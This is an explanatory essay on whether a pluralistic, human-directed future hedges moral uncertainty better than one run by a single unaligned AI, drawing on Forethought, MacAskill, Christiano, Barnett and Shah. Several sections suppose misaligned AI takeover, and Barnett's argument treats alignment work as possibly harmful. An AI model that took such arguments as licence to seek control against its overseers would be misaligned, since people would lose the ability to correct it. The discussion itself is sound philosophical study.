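# Value diversity as a hedge under moral uncertainty: human-directed and AI-directed futures compared

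## The argument and its premises

Value diversity as a hedge is an idea about who should control the long-run future when nobody knows which moral view is correct. Suppose two civilizations have a thousand star systems each. In the first, a hundred groups hold ten systems apiece, and each group runs its systems according to its own values. Some think happiness is all that matters, while others care most about knowledge, worship, or leaving nature alone. In the second, all thousand systems are run by a single optimizer, a machine that ranks every possible outcome by one standard and acts to get the highest-ranked outcome it can reach. No one in either civilization can tell which view is right. If the right one is among the hundred, the first civilization is sure to use ten systems well, while the second uses all thousand well if its optimizer has the right standard and none if it doesn't.

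Humans resemble the first civilization in one respect, since they hold many value systems. (A value system is a settled ranking of outcomes that guides how its holder uses resources.) An unaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers or users wanted it to have, might resemble the second. From this comes an argument for keeping the future under human direction:

1. We do not know what is good.
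2. If humans direct the future, they will divide its resources among many value systems.
3. The correct value system, or something near it, is probably among them.
4. A modest share of resources for the good is worth more than a small chance that the good gets everything.
5. If an AI directs the future, one value system will control nearly all resources.

Conclusion: the human-directed future is better in expectation.

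The argument associates humans with a pluralistic future, in which many holders of different value systems each control some resources, and AI with a single-goal future, in which one value system directs nearly all resources. Neither association is true by definition. A human dictator with obedient machines would bring about a single-goal future, and a million AIs that disagreed with one another might bring about a pluralistic one.

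The argument also depends heavily on the word "small" in premise 4, because no other premise addresses how likely the AI's one goal is to be the right one. Someone who expects an AI to work out the correct moral view and act on it can accept premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 but reject the conclusion.

### The terms

Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral view is correct, even when the facts are known. Some disputes that look moral are really about facts. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how a world with very advanced AI might go, gives the example of two people who disagree about legal euthanasia only because they expect different consequences from it. Better forecasts would settle that disagreement, but not whether ten billion excellent lives are better than twenty billion merely good ones.

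A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Someone who is three-quarters sure that animal pain matters as much as human pain has a credence of 0.75 in that view. Moral uncertainty is a spread of credences over rival moral views.

Expected value is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred lives, for example, has an expected value of ten lives. "Better in expectation" is therefore a weaker claim than "better", since the single optimizer in the opening case might get lucky. Value is also hard to compare across moral views, because a view based on happy lives and a view based on works of art have no common unit. The usual solution is to compare the fraction of the best achievable future that each civilization reaches, as measured by whichever view is correct.

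A value system's share is the fraction of all resources spent according to it. In the opening case, each group has a share of 1%. Shares depend on spending rather than headcount, so one owner of half the stars has a larger share than a billion tenants.

On a linear view, twice the resources, well used, produce twice the value. If only happy lives matter, for example, two galaxies full of them are twice as good as one. On a view with diminishing returns, each further unit of resources adds less value. Someone who wants the Milky Way full of flourishing people and cares little what happens beyond it has a view of this kind. Some views with diminishing returns are also bounded, meaning that past a certain point nothing could make the world any better.

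Whether premise 4 holds depends on whether the correct moral view values resources linearly or with diminishing returns. On a linear view, a guaranteed 1% of everything is worth exactly as much as a 1% chance of everything, so the modest share is better only if the AI's chance of being right is smaller than the share. Diminishing returns make the premise easier to satisfy, because the first few star systems provide most of the value. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* assumes the harder, linear case and adds that diminishing returns would probably strengthen the argument for diversity.

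A value system differs from a moral view, which is a claim about what is good. People can hold a moral view but ignore it when they decide how to use their resources. They can also have value systems with no moral content. Forethought, for example, imagines someone who wants ever more galaxies as collector's items. Premise 3 therefore requires that some powerholder uses resources according to the correct moral view, not just that someone believes it. A powerholder is anyone, human or AI, who controls a meaningful share of resources when lasting decisions are made.

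### What "the good" can mean

Premise 3 takes for granted that one value system is correct, and philosophers disagree about what that could amount to.

Moral realists think that moral facts hold whatever anyone believes, much as facts about prime numbers do, so everyone alive could be wrong about what is good. Forethought argues that if realism is true, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as very weird, even alien. This is a problem for the hedge, because the stranger the correct view is, the less likely it is to be among familiar human views, and an AI might be as able as any person to work it out. Knowing the truth also might not be enough to make someone act on it, since many people come to believe that they ought to give money to charity but don't give.

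A subjectivist denies that there are such independent facts. On the simplest version, one outcome is better than another if and only if I prefer it. A more sophisticated version appeals to what I would prefer if I had the facts and had thought things through. *The value of moral diversity* takes this view, defining the "correct" morality as the one its author would endorse on reflection. I can still be morally uncertain, since I may have little idea where my reflection would end. But premise 3 now concerns whether some powerholder will end up close to what I would have endorsed. Other people's values hedge my uncertainty only to the extent that they might match the ones I would reach on reflection. Two subjectivists could therefore apply the same argument to the same future and correctly reach different answers.

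On either reading, "something near it" is a stricter condition than it looks. Forethought imagines two people who both arrive at classical utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most happiness. They could still disagree about what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what kind of brain or computer produces the most happiness from given resources. Once technology lets each of them fill galaxies with exactly what they favour, each may see the other's galaxies as mostly waste.

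If all kinds of agents, given time and decent conditions, came to the correct moral view and acted on it, a single ruler would do as well as a million powerholders, and nobody would need a hedge. Philosophers would call this convergence, different agents reaching the same moral view after reflection. The case for diversity depends on the possibility that it won't happen. Forethought argues at length that widespread convergence of this kind is unlikely, though a surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* apparently thought that even a global dictator had a good chance of reaching the correct view.

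### How the debate developed

In 2018 Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, asked when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He wanted to know whether an AI that does not want what humans want could still build a world worth having. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a 2023 analysis that a human author drafted with the help of language models, outlines his post. Christiano distinguished whether an AI is a moral patient, a being that can suffer and whose suffering matters, from whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. An AI could deserve kindness even if its plans for the universe were worthless. He also doubted the comparison of AIs with children, which makes people feel warmly towards their successors, and thought AIs were more like powerful corporations, which are largely indifferent to humans.

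In Christiano's thought experiment, humans repeatedly simulate evolution on computers until it produces a civilization slightly less advanced than their own. They test whether that civilization is "nice", which chiefly means willing to cooperate and share control with others when it could refuse. If it passes, they hand it control of the real world. The simulated civilization may face the same choice about a civilization it simulates, and humans cannot rule out that they are in somebody else's simulation. A general policy of handing control to nice civilizations would then reward niceness at every level. He thought that a successor's moral value probably does not depend on very detailed facts about human civilization, so some unaligned successors could be good.

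He still preferred aligned AI, even if humans knew how to build an unaligned AI that would probably be a good successor. An aligned AI keeps every option open and leaves more time to think before anyone does something irreversible. The good successor was a plausible fallback if alignment proved too hard.

Christiano responds to moral uncertainty by arguing for keeping control now, so that we can reflect and decide later. The hedge instead divides resources among the candidate views, which doesn't require anybody to change their mind. It could therefore still help if the people in charge have no interest in reflecting, in which case delay is worth little. Moreover, Christiano's successor is a whole civilization, whose members would presumably disagree among themselves. If so, handing them the world would not create a single-goal future, and premise 5 would be false of it.

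In 2024, the researcher Matthew Barnett challenged the preference for human control in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts. He sees little reason, from a cosmopolitan standpoint, to regard unaligned AIs as less deserving of life and liberty, since they will probably be conscious and will have learned human moral concepts from human data. He is happy to bring them into the legal system and grant them some control of the future, as he would human children. Humans and AIs would then share control, which could leave the future more pluralistic than human direction alone would.

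In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) distinguishes the prevailing aim of avoiding futures of roughly zero value from the aim of turning good futures into great ones. He counts both human extinction and takeover by misaligned AI among the futures of roughly zero value. Barnett's challenge bears on the first aim, because an AI takeover belongs in the same class as extinction only if what the AI does afterward is worth about nothing.

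*Convergence and Compromise*, from the same series, starts from the claim that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value. It suggests there is some hope if a minority of powerholders aim at the good and trade with everyone else. MacAskill had earlier put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. The arguments in Forethought's essay raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and closer analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. These figures are personal judgements, and even the highest implies an expected loss of about nine-tenths of the possible value.

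*The value of moral diversity* then examined how many different powerholders would be best, using simple models of the chance that they include one of the rare people with the right values. Forethought argues that diversity brings gains, including trade and better reflection, but that more parties also mean more conflict and difficulty coordinating. Its main concern is AI-enabled coups and other ways a few humans could gain most of the power. The essay compares many human powerholders with few. Extending the argument to humans and AIs requires premise 5, which someone could doubt while accepting everything in the essay.

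### Two neighbouring arguments

People who want humans to keep control often have other reasons, and two of them are easy to confuse with the hedge.

The first objection is that human extinction would be terrible for the people who die. This is true whichever moral outlooks survive them, and it does not depend on any of the five premises. The objection would not apply to an AI that took control and looked after every living human in comfort, but on the diversity argument, most of the future's value might still be lost. If a varied population of AIs replaced humanity, it might preserve the hedge, but the deaths would be just as bad.

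The second is that concentrated power is unjust. Forethought regards extreme concentration as unfair and many ways of achieving it, especially coups, as illegitimate. Its models leave out these points, as well as the worry that the people who seize power tend to be the wrong people. Forethought says that including such considerations would probably favour spreading power more widely than the models alone do. The two arguments differ most clearly when a usurper happens to hold the correct values. His seizure of power is still unjust, but if we knew his values were correct, the diversity argument would give us no reason to oppose him. A fair procedure can also fail to protect diverse values. Forethought notes that a majority might vote to ban something that it cares little about and a minority values highly.

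### Where each premise could fail

Premise 1 is the hardest to deny, since only someone certain of their own moral view would reject it. Of the remaining premises, Premise 4 has to be considered first, because the number of value systems does not matter if spreading resources does not raise expected value. Premise 3 raises the questions of whether human values are more likely than AI values to include what is good, and how many independent value systems a future needs before one of them probably does. Value systems are independent if they arose separately enough that a mistake in one is little evidence of a mistake in the others, so copies of the same system count as one.

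Trade also bears on premise 4, since holders of the correct view might bargain for far more than their starting share, or lose what they had because of threats. Premises 2 and 5 are both predictions that evidence could test. Premise 2 depends on how diverse a human-directed future would be, given that wealth and political power may become concentrated. Premise 5 depends on whether a population of AIs could hold diverse values, and tests of present AI models offer some early evidence on this. Premise 5 might fail even with a single AI in full control, if that AI was unsure of its own morality and divided its resources among several moral views.

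## What spreading resources does to expected value

According to Premise 4, a modest share of resources for the good is better than a small chance that the good gets everything. If value is linear in resources, the two have the same expected value when the share equals the chance, regardless of how many moral views there are or how their followers divide the resources.

### The expected share

Suppose we have some credence in each of several moral views, and that on each view resources go to good use only if its own followers direct them. Write c₁ for our credence in view 1 and s₁ for its share, and so on. If view 3 is correct, the future achieves a fraction s₃ of the best it could have been. We don't know which view is correct, so we weight each share by the credence in its view and add up:

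expected value = c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₙsₙ

If ten views each have 10% credence and get 10% of the resources, each term is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The ten terms sum to 0.1, which is 10 out of a possible 100.

Now suppose a single ruler controls all the resources, and a lottery picks the ruler's view, giving each view a chance equal to its share under the division. If view 3 is correct, the ruler achieves everything with probability s₃ and nothing otherwise, so the expected value is s₃, as it was under the division. The same is true of the other views, so the lottery has exactly the same expected value as the division.

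The division and the lottery differ only in variance, which is how widely the possible results spread around their average. The division yields 10 whichever view is correct, while the lottery yields 100 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Similarly, in Forethought's model of human powerholders, each extra powerholder past a certain number makes the result more predictable without changing the average.

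Dividing the universe and holding a lottery for all of it still have equal expected value if we relax the assumption that everyone else's resources go to waste. Suppose that, if view 3 is correct, galaxies run by the followers of view 7 are worth 30% as much as galaxies run by the followers of view 3. Division gives the followers of view 7 their share of the galaxies for certain, while the lottery gives them a matching chance of running all of them. The expected values are therefore equal, and would be even if the followers of view 7 did harm. They can differ if value does not grow in proportion to resources, or if the groups bargain with one another, which a lone ruler cannot do.

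A planner who wanted to maximize expected value would also not spread resources. Suppose our credence in one view is 40% and the other nine views split the remaining 60% evenly. Ten equal shares still give an expected value of 10, shares that match the credences give 20, and giving everything to the most likely view gives 40.

In a real civilization, though, shares of resources depend on wealth and power rather than on anyone's credences. So if value is linear in resources, the number of value systems matters only if it changes the share we should expect the correct view to get under human direction, or the chance that the AI's goal is correct.

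### Four ways value can grow

The ten equally credible views stay the same here, and only the way value grows with the share of resources changes. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| How value grows with the share | Ten equal shares | Lottery for everything |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 10 | 10 |
| As the square root of the share | 31.6 | 10 |
| Full value from a 1% share upwards | 100 | 10 |
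| No value without more than half of all resources | 0 | 10 |

The lottery's expected value is 10 in every row because its winner has a one in ten chance of being correct and gets all the resources, which is enough for full value on any of these views. The expected value of dividing the resources depends on what a tenth of them can achieve. If value grows with the square root of resources, a tenth produces nearly a third of full value, since the square root of 0.1 is 0.316. If 1% of the resources is enough for full value, a tenth also achieves it. If the correct view needs a majority of the resources, a tenth achieves nothing, and the future is certain to be worthless because every group has only a tenth.

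Each figure for the division is also how likely a lone ruler must be to have the correct view to match the division. That chance is 31.6% in the square-root case and 100% with a 1% ceiling. In the threshold case, any chance is enough.

### Which moral views fit which case

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse sort moral views by this kind of growth in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). The paper defends the claim, which also appears in *Convergence and Compromise*, that great futures are a narrow target. It assigns extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. A future has a value of 0.3 if it is as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. This scale works for any moral view whose ranking of all gambles satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of expected utility theory, the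 standard theory of choice under risk.

The standard linear view is the total view in population ethics, on which a population's value is the sum of its members' wellbeing. Our civilization could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

Scale alone isn't enough for high value, either. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that the best use of a given amount of matter and energy is probably far better than almost any other use, much as the richest people are far richer than almost everyone else. Some of their evidence is weak. In one survey, over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but that shows little about what a galaxy of engineered minds could feel. If they are right, though, resources that other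 groups direct are worth close to nothing on the correct linear view, and the strict assumption behind the formula is roughly true.

The case with full value at 1% of the resources needs a bounded view, but not every bounded view will do. If the bound applies to the value of the universe as a whole, the view is linear in practice and spreading resources gains nothing. The universe is probably vast and may contain many other civilizations, so everything our civilization does would change the total by a tiny amount, and a smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range. To get 100 from a tenth of the resources, the bound has to be low and apply to the difference our own civilization makes.

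A low bound on value avoids a conclusion that many people would call fanatical. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of a hundred billion people living freely and happily in our solar system. But a bound has the awkward consequence that extra people eventually stop mattering. The philosopher Calvin Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, endorses Bradley Monton's reply that we can always imagine more orphans who would benefit from a decision, and that their wellbeing matters just as much as that of the orphans already counted.

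Bounded views also need a way to combine good things with bad ones, and this can cancel the advantage of spreading resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider it more natural to apply the bound to the goods and the bads separately, then add the two results. On this method, if a utopia around one star is already halfway to the upper bound, then comparable misery around one star is halfway to the lower bound, and a future that is superb everywhere else loses half its value. About 10²² stars are within reach, so misery around one in 10²² of them is enough to cause this loss.

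Suppose one of the other nine groups does something that is bad on the correct view, and that bads reach their bound as quickly as goods do. The division gets 100 for its goods and loses 100 for its bads, for a total of 0. The lottery has a 10% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of −100, so its expected value is also 0, and the division no longer has its 90-point lead. If bads have no bound and simply add up, the division and the lottery lose the same amount in expectation, so the division keeps its lead.

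The alternative is to subtract bads from goods first and apply the bound to what is left. This makes a great future much easier to reach, but small changes can then have absurd effects. In a universe where a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel a larger number of happy ones, adding one utopia around one star would raise the total from as good as extinction to nearly as good as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that only a narrow and rather implausible group of views would make a great future easy to reach. Those are also the views on which spreading resources helps most.

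They say little about views on which value grows without limit but at a slowing rate, because they think such views share the main problems of both linear and bounded ones. The square-root row is still useful as a rough picture of any view on which value approaches its bound gradually.

Threshold views mostly concern what the world as a whole should be like. *No Easy Eutopia* mentions environmentalist and suffering-focused perspectives on which the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable universe as a nature preserve. Preserving a tenth of it would not be enough if nine other groups settled the rest. Many past moral outlooks also held that what mattered was the dominance of one's own religion, nation or empire, which control of a tenth of the world would not achieve. A fair division among rivals would therefore guarantee failure on all of these views.

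### When value is a product

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, rather than their sum. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors averages 0.78, but the product of its scores is 0.02. In their toy model, each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1, and each added factor halves the expected product, which is about 0.03 with five factors.

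The effect of dividing the future depends on whether the factors of value multiply within each star system or across the whole civilization. If they multiply within each system, a system that fails on one factor is nearly worthless but does not reduce the value of the others. The future's value is then proportional to the number of systems that get every factor right, so dividing resources has the same expected value as concentrating them, as in the linear case.

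If resources are divided across the whole civilization, the result depends on whether the groups make the same mistakes. Suppose ten groups hold equal shares and value is the product of five factors, each scored by the fraction of resources whose owners get it right. If one group gets all five factors right and the other nine get all five wrong, every factor scores 0.1. The product is 0.001 out of 100, against 10 for the lottery, which is close to the threshold case. Now suppose that each of the other nine groups gets just one factor wrong, and that the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over the five factors. Four factors then score 0.8 and one scores 0.9, so the product is about 37 out of 100. The lottery still gives 10, because a lone ruler who gets even one factor entirely wrong produces a score of 0.

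This toy case gives a different reason to value diversity. No group needs to have the complete truth, as long as the groups' errors differ. But the case assumes that success in one place can offset a failing elsewhere, which many people would deny about slavery, for example.

### Comparing value across theories

We also don't know which of the four cases is right. If we give each a credence of a quarter, the division averages 35.4 and the lottery 10. This comparison favors spreading, but it assumes that a score of 100 represents the same amount of value in every row.

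Gambles fix the ratios between outcomes on one moral view but not the unit of value, so they can't show whether a difference in value is equally large on two views. Similarly, ratios between temperature differences don't determine the size of a degree. To show how much depends on the unit, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone who divides her credence equally among three utilitarian views, one unbounded, one bounded above and below, and one bounded only above. The happy solar system from the earlier gamble has a value of 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the others. If the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three views, the average is 0.533, so the happy solar system is better than a gamble with equal chances of extinction and the best feasible future.

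Fixing the unit this way has a strange consequence. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than people had thought. On this method, someone who heard the news would have had to cut the weight she gave the unbounded view to less than a billionth of what it had been, merely because there was more room for value. MacAskill and Moorhouse prefer to look for something the views agree on. The unbounded view and the view bounded only above seem to agree about how bad suffering is. In the example, the unbounded view puts the worst feasible future as far below extinction as the best is above it. The view bounded only above puts the worst 10,000 times as far below extinction as the best is above it. If the two views agree about the worst future, the best one matters 10,000 times as much on the unbounded view.

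To see how this affects premise 4, suppose human direction guarantees the correct view 10% of resources, and the AI has a 15% chance of being right. If the correct view is linear, the AI's future is better by 5 points. If full value needs only a 1% share of resources, the human future is better by 85. With equal credence in each view, the human future wins unless a point on the linear view is worth more than 17 points on the bounded one. On the method that starts from agreement about suffering, a linear point is worth thousands of bounded ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim to have settled how to make these comparisons, but they think the unbounded views should count for more on the most plausible methods. If so, the human future's large advantage on bounded views does little to support premise 4, and whether the premise holds depends almost entirely on the linear case.

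Some philosophers think there is no fact about how value compares between moral theories. In *Against Moral Hedging*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) uses a counterexample to argue against maximizing expected moral value under moral uncertainty, and argues that the approach fails because it wrongly assumes such comparisons are meaningful. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend the comparisons by appeal to a single scale of reasons common to different theories. In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) instead looks for grounds of comparison in the content of the theories, including what lies behind their judgements of value.

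On the common scale, multiplying all of a theory's stakes by a million produces a distinct theory that agrees with the original about every choice but makes each choice a million times more important. Baker argues that we can't rule out such amplified theories, because they explain everything the originals explain. Each term in the expected-share formula would then need a third factor for how much is at stake if that view is correct. A view with a tiny credence could outweigh all the others, and giving it all the resources would maximize expected value. So the method that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend for handling moral uncertainty can lead to a very uneven spread.

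Rejecting comparisons between theories doesn't obviously help the case for spreading either. One alternative is to follow the theory we find most credible, which would mean giving it all the resources. *Moral Uncertainty* shows that this advice depends on how we count theories. Under this rule, someone 60% confident in utilitarianism and 40% confident in a rival should follow utilitarianism. If she then notices that her utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, at 30% each, she should switch to the rival, although she has learned nothing against utilitarianism. Dividing resources equally among views has a related weakness, since splitting a view into two versions increases its total share.

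But some comparisons between a division and a single ruler don't need a common scale across moral views. The same book defends a principle called Dominance: if one option is better on some of the theories we find credible and equally good on all the rest, we should choose it. The division and the lottery with matching odds are equally good on every linear view, but the division is better on every view with diminishing returns. So if all our credence is in views of these two kinds, with some in each, Dominance implies that we should choose the division. The argument fails if we have any credence in a threshold view, or if the AI's chance of being right is higher than the share that the correct view would get from humans.

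### Risk aversion about moral value

So far, the lower variance from dividing resources has not counted as an advantage in itself. A person might reasonably object that a nine-in-ten chance of losing everything is bad, even when the remaining chance makes the averages equal.

It is easy to count risk aversion twice here, because diminishing returns can already reflect it. Most people would rather have $100 for certain than a coin toss for $200. Orthodox decision theory represents this preference with a utility function that has diminishing returns. If utility is the square root of the money, the sure $100 is worth 10 and the toss is worth about 7.1. *What is risk aversion* describes the complaint that this approach doesn't separate how much someone wants more money from how she feels about risk. The scale in *No Easy Eutopia* has the same feature, because it defines value by gambles. Any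 view on which a sure tenth of the resources is better than a 10% chance of all of them counts as having diminishing returns.

The philosopher John Broome argues in *The Coherence of Good* (1991) that the relation "better than" obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. If he is right, a scale of this kind always exists, but we can't tell from that alone whether it measures goodness or a mixture of goodness and caution. To ask whether we may be risk-averse about moral value, we need a separate measure of value, such as the number of lives saved.

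*Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, by the philosopher Michael Zhao, describes a game show contestant who has won $50,000 for a charity. The contestant can stop, or try the million-dollar question with a 10% chance of answering correctly and lose everything if they fail. Every dollar does as much good as the last, because each $5 buys another mosquito net. Trying the question is worth $100,000 in expectation, twice as much as stopping, yet stopping seems permissible. Zhao's other cases prompt the same reaction. If 1,000 people were infected with a deadly disease, many of us would choose to save 400 for certain over a 50% chance of saving everyone.

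Diminishing returns can't explain these reactions, because the thousandth life is worth as much as the first. Some precise theories do permit such choices. Under the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, for instance, a cautious person may shrink the probability of a gain before multiplying it by the gain's value. If we square the probability, the lottery's 10% chance of 100 counts as 1 rather than 10, while the division still counts as 10 because it is certain. A lone ruler would then need a 31.6% chance of being right to match a guaranteed tenth of the resources. This is the same figure as in the square-root case, even though value is linear in resources here.

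It is unclear how much weight these reactions deserve. Zhao notes that in Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 disease experiment, a large majority chose to save 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving 600, but a large majority chose the gamble when the experimenters described the same options in terms of deaths. Zhao thinks we should ignore risk, because we face many risky decisions and the gambles average out over a long series. If we faced the disease case 100 times, always gambling would have only a 2.8% chance of saving no more people than always playing safe. Nearly everyone would prefer the policy of gambling, and it would be odd to prefer that policy but depart from it every time.

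But this argument doesn't apply to the hedge, as Zhao acknowledges in a footnote about moral uncertainty. Gambles average out only if they are independent. If a single coin toss decides a hundred bets, each to win $200 or lose $100, they amount to one bet to win $20,000 or lose $10,000. Moral uncertainty has this structure because the same moral theory is true for every decision. Zhao also excludes any series in which the stakes of one decision swamp those of all the others, and control of the long-run future would surely be such a decision.

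A second argument for risk neutrality does not depend on repetition. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* that we should treat moral uncertainty just as we treat uncertainty about ordinary facts. Moral truths could not have been otherwise, but the same is true of the thousandth digit of π, and someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is a 7. LSE's *What ought to be our response to moral uncertainty* (2023) makes a similar point more cautiously, since risk analysts sometimes treat different kinds of uncertainty differently.

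The parity argument is compatible with risk aversion. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord assume risk neutrality only for clarity, and say we should be risk-averse about moral uncertainty if and only if we should be risk-averse about factual uncertainty. So anyone who wants the good to have a sure 1% because the alternative is too risky should also be prepared to save fewer lives for certain when a gamble would save more on average. If Zhao is right that we should gamble in everyday cases, a defender of the hedge would have to say that caution is reasonable in general but unnecessary in those cases because they are repeated. That seems coherent to me, though it makes the hedge depend on a fairly specific theory of risk.

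Baker also argues that the usual model of caution about moral value, a curve that flattens towards a ceiling, can hide enormous differences in what is at stake. Suppose one option achieves 100,000 units of value on a theory with a credence of 49%, and another achieves 10,000 on a theory with a credence of 51%. With a low ceiling, both amounts score about 100, so the second option ranks higher because its theory is slightly more credible. The same flattening could make a hedged future that achieves a tenth of what was possible look almost as good as the best one.

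The other problem Baker raises is that someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether caution is appropriate. In the earlier choice between a sure 10% and an AI with a 15% chance of being right, a risk-neutral person prefers the AI by 5 points, while someone who squares probabilities counts its chance as 2.25% and prefers the division by 7.75 points. Baker points out that we have no accepted theory for deciding between these attitudes to risk. If the AI's chance is exactly 10%, however, the risk-neutral person has no preference, and giving caution even a little weight is enough to favour the division.

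According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the best-defended forms of utilitarianism involve risk neutrality. If one of them is correct, giving up expected value to reduce variance is a mistake by the correct moral standard, even if it feels prudent to the person making the trade.

### What is left of premise 4

Premise 4 can be read as claiming that spreading resources raises expected value in itself. On that reading, it is false if the correct view is linear and we are risk-neutral, but true if the correct view has diminishing returns over the range of shares that people might actually hold. Forethought finds such diminishing returns plausible, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse think that most bounded views are linear in practice or can lose nearly all value because of a tiny amount of bads.

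Suppose human direction guarantees that 1% of resources go to the good. If value is linear in resources, premise 4 holds only if the AI's chance of being right is below 1%. If value grows with the square root of resources, or is linear but probabilities are squared, the premise holds up to a 10% chance. If 1% of resources is enough for full value, it holds unless the AI is certain to be right. On a threshold view, it never holds.

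These figures assume that someone with resources holds the correct view. If the chance of that is only 50%, even the most favourable case has an expected value of 50 out of 100, so a low bound can't make up for a failure of premise 3.

A weaker reading of premise 4 assumes neither diminishing returns nor caution. If the correct view's expected share of resources under human direction is larger than the AI's chance of having the correct goal, the human-directed future is better on any linear view, and its lead is at least as large on any view with diminishing returns. This result can fail only on threshold views and similar ones. Premise 4 then depends on how the expected share compares with the AI's chance, and so on whether human values are any more likely than an AI's to include what is good.

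## Whether human values are likelier to include what is good

Premise 3 is that the correct value system, or something near it, is among human ones. But an AI might hold it too, so on a linear view the conclusion also depends on the claim that human values are more likely than an AI's to include what is good.

Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) argues that we have only weak reasons to believe human values are likelier than AI values to include what is good. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, and Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, disagreed at length in the comments. All three mostly discussed total utilitarianism, which is a linear view and so the hard case for the hedge. Barnett also considered people who want the human species to survive for its own sake, and people who care mainly about those alive now. He thinks aligning AIs with human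 preferences is clearly valuable on both views, so his doubts concern only the impartial, long-run case.

### Barnett's case

A total utilitarian doesn't care whose happiness fills the universe, so she wouldn't value matching an AI's preferences to ours for its own sake. She would value it if aligned AIs were more likely than unaligned ones to be conscious or to want to create conscious beings, but Barnett doubts both.

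Many people picture an unaligned AI as a paperclip maximizer, a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Barnett points out that such a machine could be conscious and enjoy making paperclips, much as a person enjoys owning a luxury watch. Octopuses and humans seem to have evolved consciousness separately, since their last common ancestor was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Most theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which an AI could do as well as an animal. These arguments are suggestive at best, and his main evidence that octopuses are conscious is that many people think so.

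For the hedge, an AI's preferences matter more than whether it is conscious, because one contented ruler would add almost no value to a universe of empty galaxies. On preferences, Barnett starts by observing that few people are total utilitarians and that birth rates are falling around the world. When people create conscious beings, they usually do so for non-utilitarian reasons, as when farmers raise animals for meat. Many human preferences even conflict with utilitarian aims. Most people would rather leave wild habitats alone than intervene to reduce the suffering of the animals in them, and they would presumably object to data centers on protected land even if these ran enormous numbers of happy minds. By utilitarian standards, an AI that cared less about untouched nature could do more good than one that respected human wishes.

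Since AIs learn moral concepts from human writing, Barnett expects even an unaligned AI to have preferences somewhat like ours. If it is also conscious, it might care about conscious experience for the same reason some people do. He concludes that unaligned AIs could be about as utilitarian as humans, or more so. He puts the probability that alignment work is harmful from a utilitarian perspective at over 30%, perhaps over 40%.

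### Shah's toy model

Shah replied that it seems "pretty wild" to expect total utilitarian values to do better under AIs, whose values we don't know, than under humans, some of whom we know are total utilitarians. He illustrated this with a toy model that grants most of Barnett's assumptions. In the model, a million different sets of values are consistent with humanity's broad moral concepts. Humans hold a thousand of these sets, including Shah's own, and each of the thousand gets equal weight. In a human-directed future, Shah's values get 1/1,000 of the weight.

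An unaligned AI draws its values at random from the same million. Say that it draws S sets and weights them equally. The probability that Shah's values are among them is S/1,000,000, and if they are, they get 1/S of the weight. Their expected weight is

(S/1,000,000) × (1/S) = 1/1,000,000

The number of sets of values the AI holds does not change the expected share that goes to Shah's values. An AI with one set has a one-in-a-million chance of giving Shah's values everything, while an AI with a thousand sets has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving them a thousandth. Judged by Shah's values, human direction is a thousand times better than either.

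The cancellation happens for the same reason that dividing resources and holding a lottery for all of them have equal expected value. The thousandfold advantage therefore comes from the assumption that Shah's values are certainly in the human pool, not from humans having many values and the AI having few. More diversity among humans would reduce the advantage, since Shah's values would get only 1/10,000 of the weight if humans held 10,000 sets.

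Someone who is morally uncertain can't assume that the correct view is in the human pool. If the probability that it is there is p, its expected weight under human direction is p/1,000, which is more than the 1/1,000,000 expected under AI direction whenever p is above 0.1%. A thousand sets picked at random from the million would also have a 0.1% chance of including the correct one, so the two futures tie if human values are no better than a random sample. Premise 3 helps the argument only to the extent that humans do better than chance at finding what is good.

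The model also leaves out any link between human values and the AI's, and Barnett's point about human writing bears on that link. If there is an even chance that training gives the AI values from the human pool, and it otherwise draws from the whole million, Shah's values get an expected weight of about 1/2,000. That is half of what humans would give them, instead of a thousandth. If the chance is only 10%, they get about a tenth. Nobody knows the real chance. Shah said he meant the model only to show why anyone would dislike re-rolling their values, other things being equal, and that how much to worry in a real case depends on the correlation between the old values and the new ones.

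### Generational change

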